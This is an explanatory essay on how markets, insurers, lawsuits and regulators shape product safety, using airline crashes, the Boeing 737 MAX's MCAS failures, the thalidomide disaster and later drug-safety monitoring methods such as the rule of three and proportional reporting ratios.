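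Savage gives two exceptions. The first is long-distance routes where airlines from rich and poor countries compete. Using data from 2000 to 2007, the statistician Arnold Barnett estimated the risk of death per flight at about 1 in 14 million for airlines from traditional first-world countries, 1 in 2 million for those from newly industrialized countries, and 1 in 800,000 for those from other developing countries. The second is routes where small regional jets compete with larger aircraft. Many passengers believe, rightly or wrongly, that the regional jets are less safe and their pilots less experienced. Savage did not know whether passengers on either kind of route chose their airline for safety, or whether the airline that seemed less safe had to charge less.

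Even the largest of Barnett's differences in risk is too small for passengers to discover from their own experience. Someone who took 20 flights a year at the highest of the three risks would, on average, be on one fatal flight every 40,000 years.

When safety is hidden, airlines are also tempted to spend less on it, because they save money at once while any extra crashes may come years later. The temptation should be greatest for airlines that are short of money. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the economic research, reports Rose's earlier study of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating profit margin was 5 percentage points higher, it had about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist for the largest. But a Canadian study found that higher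 margins went with more accidents among smaller airlines, so the evidence that airlines cut spending on safety when money is short is suggestive at best.

### What a crash costs an airline

Passengers who cannot judge an airline's safety beforehand might still avoid it after a crash. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988), the best-known test of this, compared how many people flew with an airline after a crash with an estimate of how many would have flown without one. Before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, crashes had little or no effect on demand. In the 13 crashes studied between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost business equal to about 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, and even this result was barely statistically significant.

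Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage cites Wong and Yeh, who studied crashes there between 1981 and 1999 and found that after a crash, an airline's monthly traffic fell by about 22% for two and a half months on average. The total loss was about 55% of a month's traffic, roughly four times the American loss. Other airlines' traffic also fell temporarily, by 5%, so a crash could cost an airline's competitors money too, as the manufacturers of the 1920s had found.

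Investors reacted only mildly to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman's data include 62 crashes with passengers on board. Rose reports that in these crashes the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5% over two days, with an average first-day loss of about $12 million in 1990 prices. If such a crash killed 100 people, shareholders would have lost $120,000 per death, less than the $200,000, in early-1970s prices, that Ford's fuel-leak memo used as the cost of a death to society. The comparison leaves out what insurers paid for the aircraft and the victims, but it is consistent with Borenstein and Zimmerman's conclusion that shareholders lose little compared with the total social cost.

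Insurers may impose some of the discipline that passengers do not. Mitchell and Maloney, in another study that Rose reviews, found that after a crash caused by pilot error, higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of the fall in the airline's value. Shares fell about half as much when the airline was not to blame, but the samples were too small to show that the difference was real.

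The revenue and share-value figures are also hard to reconcile. The airlines involved in the 13 later crashes lost an average of over $100 million in revenue, far more than the fall in their share values, and those that lost more revenue did not see larger falls in their shares. Rose therefore warns against treating the revenue estimate as precise.

### Whether markets discipline aircraft makers

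A crash that suggests a design fault could hurt the manufacturer more than the airline. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied fatal crashes that cast doubt on the aircraft and found that the manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in share value. He argued that regulation and lawsuits did not explain the whole loss. If so, the rest reflected sales that investors expected the manufacturer to lose, and the fear of losing them would encourage safe design even if passengers knew nothing about engineering.

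Rose thought it premature to draw that conclusion. Chalk's sample contained 19 accidents, and much of his average may come from one of them, the crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago in May 1979. The crash killed 273 people, and shares in the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of their value, or $100 million, in the first four days. They fell another 10% when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the planes. Chalk found no statistically significant losses in share value after crashes of Boeing or Lockheed aircraft.

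The grounding makes the cause of these losses hard to identify. Investors may have expected airlines to lose confidence in McDonnell Douglas, or they may have expected the FAA to order expensive repairs. The shares of other airlines that owned DC-10s fell 2.9% after the grounding, while shares of airlines without them were unaffected. When a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the FAA did not ground the type, and McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the market.

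Passengers did not stay away from the DC-10 for long after its crashes. A study of 18 routes found no systematic change in the six months after the Chicago crash. After the Sioux City crash, about one in three people who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks, but within eight weeks bookings were back to within 10% of their previous level.

Rose adds that a weak reaction does not prove that reputation fails to discipline companies. People expect airlines to crash occasionally, so one accident may reasonably leave their opinion of an airline unchanged. If customers would desert any company that became careless, companies might take care, and customers would rarely have reason to leave. Researchers cannot distinguish this from customers paying no attention by studying ordinary crashes. A manufacturer that had been careless would provide a better test.

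### How airlines' demands shaped the MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to the Airbus A320neo, whose new engines burned less fuel. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order Airbuses. *Boeing 737 Max*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes how Boeing responded with a fourth generation of the 737, which had entered service in the 1960s, instead of a new design. This let Boeing reach the market sooner and use the lighter approval process for changes to an existing aircraft.

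Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to fly the new model without costly simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each MAX if regulators required that training. Like the engine guarantee in JetBlue's contract, the promised discount gave the maker a financial reason to meet the buyer's wishes. But JetBlue's guarantee rewarded reliability, while the Southwest discount gave Boeing a reason to play down any difference pilots might need to learn about.

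The larger engines sat further forward and higher than the old ones, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the MAX handle like its predecessor. When a sensor on the side of the nose indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

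In Boeing's early design, MCAS needed two signals to act, a steep angle and a high g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended it to slower flight, removed the g-force condition and let it move the tail about four times as far. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single false reading could now make it push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing considered this acceptable because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. On that assumption, a failure would not be catastrophic, so the system did not need the extreme reliability that regulators demand of critical systems. As a hypothetical example, if a sensor gave a seriously false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, 400 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would have 12 such readings a year, and Boeing would be relying on the pilots to respond correctly each time. Software that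 compared the two sensors could have detected nearly all of these false readings and switched itself off.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX had asked the FAA to agree to this, and the FAA officials who decided on training did not know how powerful the software had become.

### The sensor indicator and the disagreement alert

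Boeing sold airlines an optional cockpit display that showed the angle of attack. A separate alert was supposed to warn pilots on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with the optional display, about 20% of the fleet.

Boeing meant a safety alert to be standard on the 737 MAX, but by mistake the alert worked only on planes with an optional display. News reports often said, not quite accurately, that Boeing charged extra for a vital safety warning. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in an update three years later. It did not tell the FAA or most of its customers until after the first crash, so airlines that declined the display did not know that they were also giving up the alert.

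The alert might not have saved either aircraft, because it would not have included any information about MCAS or how to stop it. But it could have helped mechanics. The Lion Air aircraft had the same trouble on the flight before its crash, and a message that the sensors disagreed would have pointed them towards the faulty part.

### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check and approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it could not hire enough specialists to do all the work itself. These employees know the aircraft well, but they work for the company whose schedule depends on their approval. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA at first kept some decisions about MCAS for its own engineers but later delegated them to Boeing.

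An expert regulator might still have caught the fault, but Boeing's safety assessment described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS. Some of the people who could have questioned the reliance on one sensor did not know how the final system worked. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, according to Governance for Stakeholders' *Boeing case study* (2022).

### Two crashes in less than five months

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). On both flights, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

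Boeing and the FAA suspected MCAS after the first crash. They told pilots how to switch off the motor that MCAS used, and Boeing began rewriting the software. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its working life. The agency let the aircraft keep flying, reasoning that pilots who knew about the problem could manage until the new software was ready. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor, but by then they could not move the tail by hand, apparently because the aircraft was flying too fast.

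Like the Comet, the 737 MAX stayed in service after one crash, and a second aircraft was lost. But Boeing and the FAA had largely found the cause of the first crash before the second loss, whereas the Comet's investigators had not.

Investors were no more cautious than the regulator. Boeing's shares dropped after the Lion Air crash but soon recovered and reached a record high in early March 2019, days before the second crash. Investors may have relied on what the company told them. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors, partly by saying after the first crash that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown.

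### What the crashes cost Boeing

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and most other countries had done the same before the FAA did on 13 March. About 400 were in service, and Boeing had more than 4,000 in production or on order (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing 737 MAX*, 2024). The FAA ended its grounding after 20 months. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once for each event. Pilots now had to train in a simulator.

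Some of the amounts below overlap, because Boeing's estimate included compensation to airlines.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Boeing's January 2020 estimate of the cost of the grounding | $18.6 billion |
| Criminal settlement, 2021 | $2.5 billion |
| Settlement of a shareholder lawsuit against directors, 2021 | $237.5 million |
| Settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, 2022 | $200 million |
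| Second agreement with prosecutors, 2025 | $1.1 billion |

Only $243.6 million of Boeing's 2021 settlement was a criminal penalty, although Wise's *Who Will Rid Us of This Cursed Plane?* calls the full amount, over $2.5 billion, a fine. The rest was $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Prosecutors based the penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. That saving was about 1.3% of Boeing's estimated loss from the grounding, so on the saving alone, the decision made financial sense only if the chance of such a disaster was below 1.3%. Boeing also avoided the training to keep its customers. But it misjudged the risk even though it had far more to lose than it could gain from cheaper training.

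The criminal case lasted much longer than the grounding. Prosecutors had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA and had agreed to drop the charge if it improved its compliance. In May 2024 they decided it had not. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the case at the government's request, under a new $1.1 billion agreement that included $455 million for Boeing's own safety and compliance work. The only person charged, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, had been acquitted in 2022. In the first civil trial over the Ethiopian crash, also in November 2025, a jury awarded one victim's family more than $28 million.

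Boeing's customers punished it less than these figures suggest. It had more cancellations than new orders in 2019, and in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, it removed over 1,000 aircraft from its order book. Southwest, United and Ryanair then placed large new orders for the MAX. In 2025 Boeing won 1,173 net orders, compared with 889 for Airbus. Airbus was the only other large supplier for an airline that wanted to leave Boeing. It had a waiting list of several years, and the airline would have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics.

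This evidence partly supports Chalk. The MAX hurt Boeing far more than the crashes in his sample hurt the manufacturers of those planes. But most of the cost came from the grounding, as Rose had suspected in the case of the DC-10. Without the grounding, airlines would have kept flying the MAX, as they did after the Lion Air crash, and Boeing would have owed them little for lost business.

Boeing still had manufacturing problems after these losses. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts, though nobody died. The Nation (2024) reported that by April Boeing's shares had fallen 29% that year and its chief executive was leaving. The company also tied more of its employees' bonuses to safety and quality (Hetzner, 2024, *Boeing ups employee incentives to build safer planes*). The FAA limited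 how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month and did not raise the limit until October 2025.

Stricter rules can also do harm. The Cato Institute warned during the grounding that regulators would overreact, raising fares and pushing travellers onto the roads, where they are more likely to die. Rose had examined the reverse effect, including a study that estimated that cheaper flights after deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year by drawing people out of their cars. She thought that figure far too high, but even a fifth of it would exceed 300 lives a year, more than the number of American airline passengers killed in any of the previous ten years. This is a good reason to consider a rule's side effects, but comparing two sensors would have added almost nothing to fares.

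### Downer's explanation of airline safety

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) expands his earlier argument that airliners are reliable because makers change designs slowly and learn from experience in service. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft almost continuously, which reveals rare faults. Investigators then study each failure, and engineers correct the design without changing much else, so past flights remain a good guide to future ones.

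This requires makers to give up attractive ideas. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised lighter aircraft and lower fuel bills, but Downer wrote in his earlier paper that manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. Waiting made business sense because an airliner that is unreliable, or that people think is unreliable, can be a commercial disaster. Concorde was the great exception, with a new shape and new materials. Only 14 were in service, and they had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. One crash is too few to give a precise rate, but ordinary airliners have far fewer fatal crashes per flight.

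The MAX fits this theory even though Boeing kept the design of the 737 unusually stable. MCAS was new to the 737, so decades of experience with older models could not reveal how it would fail. Boeing used the software to make the MAX feel like earlier 737s, which helped it avoid simulator training and made the change look smaller than it was. A stable design is a safeguard only if makers and regulators recognize which parts have changed.

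In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer acknowledges that no rule can perfectly define a "light modification", so companies have to decide for themselves, often at great expense and without figures to justify the decision. He calls the MAX's design faults avoidable and suspects that Boeing's managers had become less willing to make such decisions. This is plausible, though a few failures can't establish how a whole company's culture changed.

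The MAX is harder to reconcile with the idea that costly failures keep manufacturers careful. The prospect of losing billions of dollars did not lead Boeing to compare readings from two sensors already on the aircraft. The cost of delay and retraining was certain and immediate, while a crash seemed remote, and Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would prevent one. The industry did learn from the failure, as Downer's account predicts, but only after two crashes.

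### Surviving a crash

Downer also points out that the industry defines safety almost entirely by how often aircraft crash, rather than by how many people survive. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, concluded that more passengers might have survived crashes if they had been better protected from impact, smoke and fire, or had been able to get out more easily. ETSC's *Increasing the Survival Rate in Aircraft Accidents*, from a European transport safety group, recommended stronger seat fixings, smoke hoods and three-point harnesses. Airliners still give most passengers only a lap belt, decades after Volvo put three-point belts in its cars.

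The commercial incentives for this equipment are weak. It adds cost or weight to every flight, passengers can't compare their chances of survival when they book, and a crash damages the maker's reputation even if many people live. Because airliners rarely crash, companies may also save more lives by spending the money on preventing crashes. Much of the progress in cabin safety and health has come from regulators. GAO counted 18 actions the FAA had completed to make cabins safer or healthier, including a requirement for safer seats.

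## Thalidomide, a drug sold on its safety

Airlines seldom advertise their safety, but thalidomide's manufacturers made safety its main selling point. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the sedative as Contergan in October 1957, and customers could buy it without a prescription. Its main competitors, the barbiturates, could kill in an overdose. As Gaw (2013) writes in *Saving Marilyn*, drug companies knew that a safer sedative would offer "a huge commercial advantage". Time's *Medicine* reported in 1962 that 188 people were known to have survived suicide attempts with thalidomide.

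Doctors could see the risk of overdose, since they knew what barbiturates could do and saw that patients survived large doses of thalidomide. But the advertising made claims well beyond safety in overdose. The British distributor, a subsidiary of the drinks firm Distillers Company, titled a 1958 publication *Safe sedation 'Distaval' 25 mg. thalidomide per tablet*. Other British advertisements called the drug "non-toxic", according to the Thalidomide Trust's *History of Thalidomide*. Grünenthal recommended Contergan for restless children and described it as "excellent for babies".

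The safety claim sold many tablets. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, reports that in the winter of 1960 Contergan brought in more than 1 million marks a month, almost half of Grünenthal's turnover. The company's head of research, Heinrich Mückter, also had a personal stake in sales, since his share of the profits on its products came to over 1.9 million marks between 1951 and 1961, according to *Before thalidomide*.

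### What the companies had tested

The claim of safety rested largely on tests in mice. *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) describes the paper that Grünenthal's scientists published in 1956. A barbiturate killed half of a group of mice at 300 mg per kilogram of body weight, but thalidomide did not kill mice even at more than 5,000 mg/kg. The scientists never measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. Thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, and the mice had absorbed very little of it.

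George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, warned in 1960 that poor absorption might explain the result. He later found that thalidomide was highly toxic to mice when finely ground and mixed with sugar solution. Grünenthal had just begun selling a similar liquid for children.

The tests on people were no better. In the first published trial, a doctor gave thalidomide to 300 patients, with no placebo group, and did not report how long they took it.

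Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. Ruthenberg argues that neither regulators nor manufacturers asked for such tests then, and that nobody would have known which animal to use. Botting disagrees, noting that the developer of another sedative, meprobamate, had mated treated rats and examined their young in work published in 1954. Somers gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits only after Distillers had withdrawn it, and within five months he had published a report of young with shortened limbs. Rats more often lost the fetuses, so a test on rats might have shown only small litters, but even that would have been a reason to investigate.

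### The first warnings

The first sign of trouble was nerve damage in adults. In October 1959 a neurologist asked Grünenthal whether Contergan could have caused it in three patients who had taken the drug for a year. The company answered that it had heard of no such side effects, although pharmacists and doctors had been reporting cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. It also tried to persuade another neurologist, who had 20 cases, to withdraw or delay his paper.

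In April 1960, Mückter wrote in an internal document that "everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement", because so much of the company's income came from over-the-counter sales. By the end of May 1961, there were at least 1,300 known cases of nerve damage, and Grünenthal was taking steps to make Contergan a prescription drug.

Babies had been suffering worse harm for years. The first known victim, born without ears on 25 December 1956, was the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had brought samples home. Doctors then began to see phocomelia, an extremely rare condition until then, in which the hands or feet grow close to the body because the long bones of the limb are short or missing. One German clinic had four cases of limb deformity in the 1950s and then 13 in ten months.

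In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar malformations in May and June 1961. Their mothers had all taken thalidomide and no other drug. He persuaded his hospital to stop using it and told Distillers' Australian staff, but the company's British office did not receive his report until 21 November.

The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz reached the same conclusion independently. A father who had read about the nerve damage told Lenz that he blamed Contergan, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. In a lecture reproduced in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, Lenz said he first suspected the drug on 11 November 1961 and telephoned Grünenthal five days later. The company withdrew the drug only after a newspaper published his suspicions on 26 November. Distillers withdrew its brands on 2 December, but companies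 in several other countries, including Canada, Italy and Japan, kept selling thalidomide for months.

### A common harm that nobody had measured

Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. The historian Klausen gives a figure of at least 10,000 affected living children by late 1961, about half of them in West Germany, and cites an estimate that about 40% of victims died before their first birthday. The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society* estimates that more than 24,000 births were affected. The Science Museum Group's *Two boxes of ‘Distaval Forte’ thalidomide tablets* says that up to 147,000 families may have been affected. Thalidomide also caused miscarriages and stillbirths, which few doctors would have connected with a sleeping pill, and many prescription records are missing.

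Even in the worst-affected places, most babies were healthy. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the malformations in 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg. But most mothers there had not taken thalidomide during the dangerous period, which *Age-related changes in patients with upper limb thalidomide embryopathy* gives as 20 to 36 days after conception. One or two tablets in that period could be enough to cause malformations. McBride reported severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general.

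A risk that high is easy to detect. If a drug harms a fraction p of exposed babies, the chance that a study of n pregnancies includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If the risk was 20%, as McBride's figure suggested, a study of only 20 pregnancies would have had a 99% chance of including an affected baby, and on average would have included four. His figure came from one doctor's patients and may be too high. But even if the true risk was 5%, a study of 60 pregnancies would have had a 95% chance of including an affected baby. Doctors would have noticed even one or two cases, because the malformation was so unusual.

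Thalidomide therefore does not fit neatly into a hypothesis that contrasts visible risks with rare ones. The risk to those exposed was high, and an ordinary test could have revealed it, but nobody ran the test. Expectant mothers would surely have paid for a sedative that was safe for their babies. They believed they already had one, so their demand gave Grünenthal no reason to check whether they were right.

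### What Grünenthal and Distillers paid

In May 1968 seven Grünenthal executives went on trial on charges including negligent homicide. The court ended the case in December 1970 without a verdict, following a settlement, according to the photo agency picture alliance. As a result, no court decided how much the company had known. Grünenthal paid 100 million marks to about 5,000 German victims, the broadcaster DW reports, an average of 20,000 marks each. The total equaled about eight years of Contergan sales at the 1960 rate, but victims said it did not cover the earnings they had lost. Grünenthal announced another €50 million in 2008 and apologized in 2012.

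British families had to prove that the mother had taken thalidomide, often without medical records. In 1968 Distillers settled with the families of 62 children for 40% of their assessed damages. By September 1972 the company had offered the remaining families a fund of £3.25 million, which the Sunday Times called "grotesquely out of proportion to the injuries suffered", as the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom (A/30) (No 1)* records.

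The newspaper's campaign achieved more than the lawsuits had. Posters urged people to boycott Distillers' gin, and in 1973 the company agreed to put £20 million into a trust and make lump-sum payments. Time's *Law* calculated that the average offer per child had risen sevenfold. Distillers could afford this because it had a large drinks business. Even so, since 2010 the British government has paid grants towards survivors' health needs.

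### Frances Kelsey and the 1938 law

American law already required drug companies to provide evidence of safety, because of an earlier disaster. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* explains that the case helped bring about the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The act required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then had 60 days to object, and if it didn't, the company could sell the drug.

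The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started there the month before, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that many of the doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies". A chemist and a second pharmacologist also found problems, including uncertainty about how well the body absorbed the drug. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Kelsey did not yet think that thalidomide was dangerous, only that Merrell had not shown it to be safe.

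Each time Kelsey judged the evidence incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit. The company had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, according to Warsh (2018), and wanted to start selling before Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage from thalidomide. She reasoned that a drug that harmed adults after a few months might also harm a fetus, and asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had studied only late pregnancy, after the limbs have formed. It offered to add a label warning, and its representative argued that so many people had used the drug that any problem would already have appeared. Kelsey was still waiting for better evidence when Grünenthal withdrew Contergan. She did not foresee the malformations, and said later that her objections had been theoretical. But the law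 required Merrell to prove the drug was safe, so she did not need to know what the harm would be.

The law barely regulated drug trials. Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to an estimated 20,000 patients. The company told many of them that approval was close and that they did not need to keep detailed records. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

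The FDA found about 17 affected children in the United States, and the mothers of roughly half had obtained the drug abroad. The count left out stillbirths and was probably too low. Ruthenberg writes that one of Merrell's investigators, an obstetrician in Cincinnati, had delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had malformations typical of thalidomide. In *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, an American survivors' group rejects the idea that the country escaped the drug's harm.

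Kelsey's delay also helped mislead a paediatrician in Germany. In August 1961 he found that five of 20 mothers of malformed babies mentioned Contergan. He dismissed the connection because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely, and he knew of no similar epidemic in the United States.

Other countries' experience suggests that regulators could prevent the harm, though some failed to. East Germany did not approve Contergan and had almost no cases, DW reports. Canada allowed Merrell's subsidiary to sell thalidomide on prescription from April 1961. In Sweden the drug was available only on prescription from the start, yet it harmed more than 100 children.

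### The laws that followed

Congress had been arguing about drug laws for years before thalidomide. After the press reported in the summer of 1962 on Kelsey's work and Merrell's trials, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and could no longer gain approval just because the FDA had missed a deadline. They also had to get patients' consent to trials. Rules issued in 1963 required them to send the FDA their animal results and trial plans before giving a drug to people.

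The rules on trials and consent dealt directly with what Merrell had done, but the requirement to prove effectiveness did not, because thalidomide did help people sleep.

Britain had no system for checking the safety of new drugs before sale. A committee had classified thalidomide as a "new drug of proved value" in 1958, but only to set its price and tax treatment. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, which reviewed companies' test results before a drug went on sale and later collected reports of side effects. Companies cooperated voluntarily until a 1968 law introduced compulsory licences. The industry's experts recommended testing new drugs on pregnant animals of two species, including rabbits.

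West Germany's first national medicines law, passed in 1961, required companies to register their drugs but not to prove them safe. Parliament tightened it in 1964, and a 1976 law required proof of safety and effectiveness before sale.

### Peltzman on the cost of delay

Peltzman, the economist who doubted that car safety rules saved lives, was just as critical of the 1962 amendments. In a 1973 article he counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a single chemical that nobody had sold before.

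| Period | New chemical entities a year in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 |
| 1955–58 | 42 |
| 1959–62 | 44 |
| 1963–66 | 17 |
| 1967–70 | 15 |

The average fell by about 60% after the amendments. If the FDA had mainly been rejecting useless drugs, a larger share of the remaining ones should have worked, but Peltzman found no clear improvement. He concluded that the amendments did more harm than good, even counting the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, reports his estimate of the net cost: $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

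Economists argued over these results, starting with a reply by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The thalidomide scandal and the new law came at the same time, so companies and doctors might have become more cautious about new drugs even without the law. Useful new chemicals may also have become harder to find. Later researchers compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Drug research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States, so the amendments probably explain only part of the American decline.

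There is more agreement that regulation made new drugs more expensive to develop. The Cato Institute, which favours less regulation, put the cost of developing one at $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that regulation was a major cause of higher costs and risks, and that innovation had become concentrated in large multinational firms.

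Patients who die waiting for a useful drug are much harder to identify than children harmed by a bad one, so a regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving a drug too soon than too late. But Peltzman's criticism applies more to the amendments as a whole than to Kelsey's question about pregnancy. A study of a few dozen pregnancies would have cost little compared with the years of trials that companies later needed to prove effectiveness.

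*Peltzman Revisited* applies his approach to more recent changes. It finds that the faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. It also accounts for a harm that earlier studies left out. People waiting for an approved drug may turn to unsafe or useless treatments that the FDA does not regulate.

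## Rare adverse drug reactions and compulsory monitoring

A small study could have revealed the danger of thalidomide, but many other drug reactions are too rare for even a careful company to find before a drug goes on sale. After thalidomide, governments therefore built systems for pharmacovigilance, which means collecting and analyzing reports of harm from medicines already on sale. Drug companies have sometimes found and disclosed such harm themselves, but they have often not done the safety studies they promised.

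### The rule of three

Suppose that a drug causes a certain reaction in a fraction p of patients. If a company tests it on n people, the chance that none of them has the reaction is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest risk still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

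p ≈ 3/n

If none of the n patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, the company still can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, a risk of that size would mean about 1,000 cases.

| Patients tested | Highest plausible risk if none is affected | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 reaction |
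|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

The rule of three divides three by the number of trial patients to estimate the highest likely frequency of a reaction that none of them had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975. Regulators tell companies to use it for reactions that appear only after sale, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The resulting estimate can be far above the true frequency. If a reaction didn't occur among 3,000 trial patients, the rule puts its frequency at up to 1 in 1,000, even if the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

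A drug reaction is much harder to detect when it resembles a common illness. If 1% of patients would normally have a heart attack in a given year and a drug raises this to 1.1%, the drug causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 163,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug instead caused a disease that almost nobody otherwise gets, also in 1 patient per 1,000, a trial that gave it to 3,000 patients would have a 95% chance of including a case, and one or two cases might be enough to make researchers suspect the drug.

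These calculations assume that trial patients are like the people who later take the drug. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, points out that companies often test drugs on fairly uniform groups, without the other illnesses and medicines that patients have outside trials, and that many trials are too short to reveal harm from long use. Yale research covered in KFF Health News' *As Push Grows For Ever Faster Approvals* found that nearly a third of drugs recently approved in the US later needed a major safety action, such as a new warning.

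### From a doctor's report to a warning

Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, asking doctors to report suspected reactions on yellow cards. Patients and drug companies now report them too, according to MHRA's *Yellow Card interactive Drug Analysis Profiles (iDAPs)*. In 1968 ten countries began pooling their reports in a World Health Organization (WHO) programme, since a rare reaction may produce only one or two reports in any one country. The European Union has its own database, which EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* calls one of the pillars of its safety monitoring. Doctors in Britain and the United States mostly report voluntarily, but companies must report the reactions they learn about. American law gives them 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected.

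Analysts then look for a signal, meaning a pattern of reports that deserves investigation. One simple method compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all others. Suppose that a database holds 400 reports about a new drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, of which 1,000 do. The proportional reporting ratio is

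(20/400) ÷ (1,000/100,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

If the new drug were like the others, analysts would expect about four reports of liver failure instead of 20. A common rule of thumb is that a reaction is worth investigating if there are at least three reports, at least twice as many as expected, and chance seems an unlikely explanation based on a statistical test.

A signal doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. News coverage may have prompted doctors to report one reaction and not others, or the patients may already have had liver disease. GAO describes a man whose heart stopped after he received three drugs before cataract surgery, two of them anaesthetics that can affect the heart. The FDA's reviewer could not establish whether the third drug was the cause.

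Researchers follow up signs of a possible adverse reaction with a study, often using medical records. A 2007 law required the FDA to build a system for this, now called Sentinel, and set a goal of covering 100 million patients by 2012. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's analysis on them and send back summaries. Unlike voluntary reports, Sentinel's data can be used to count patients who took a drug and stayed well.

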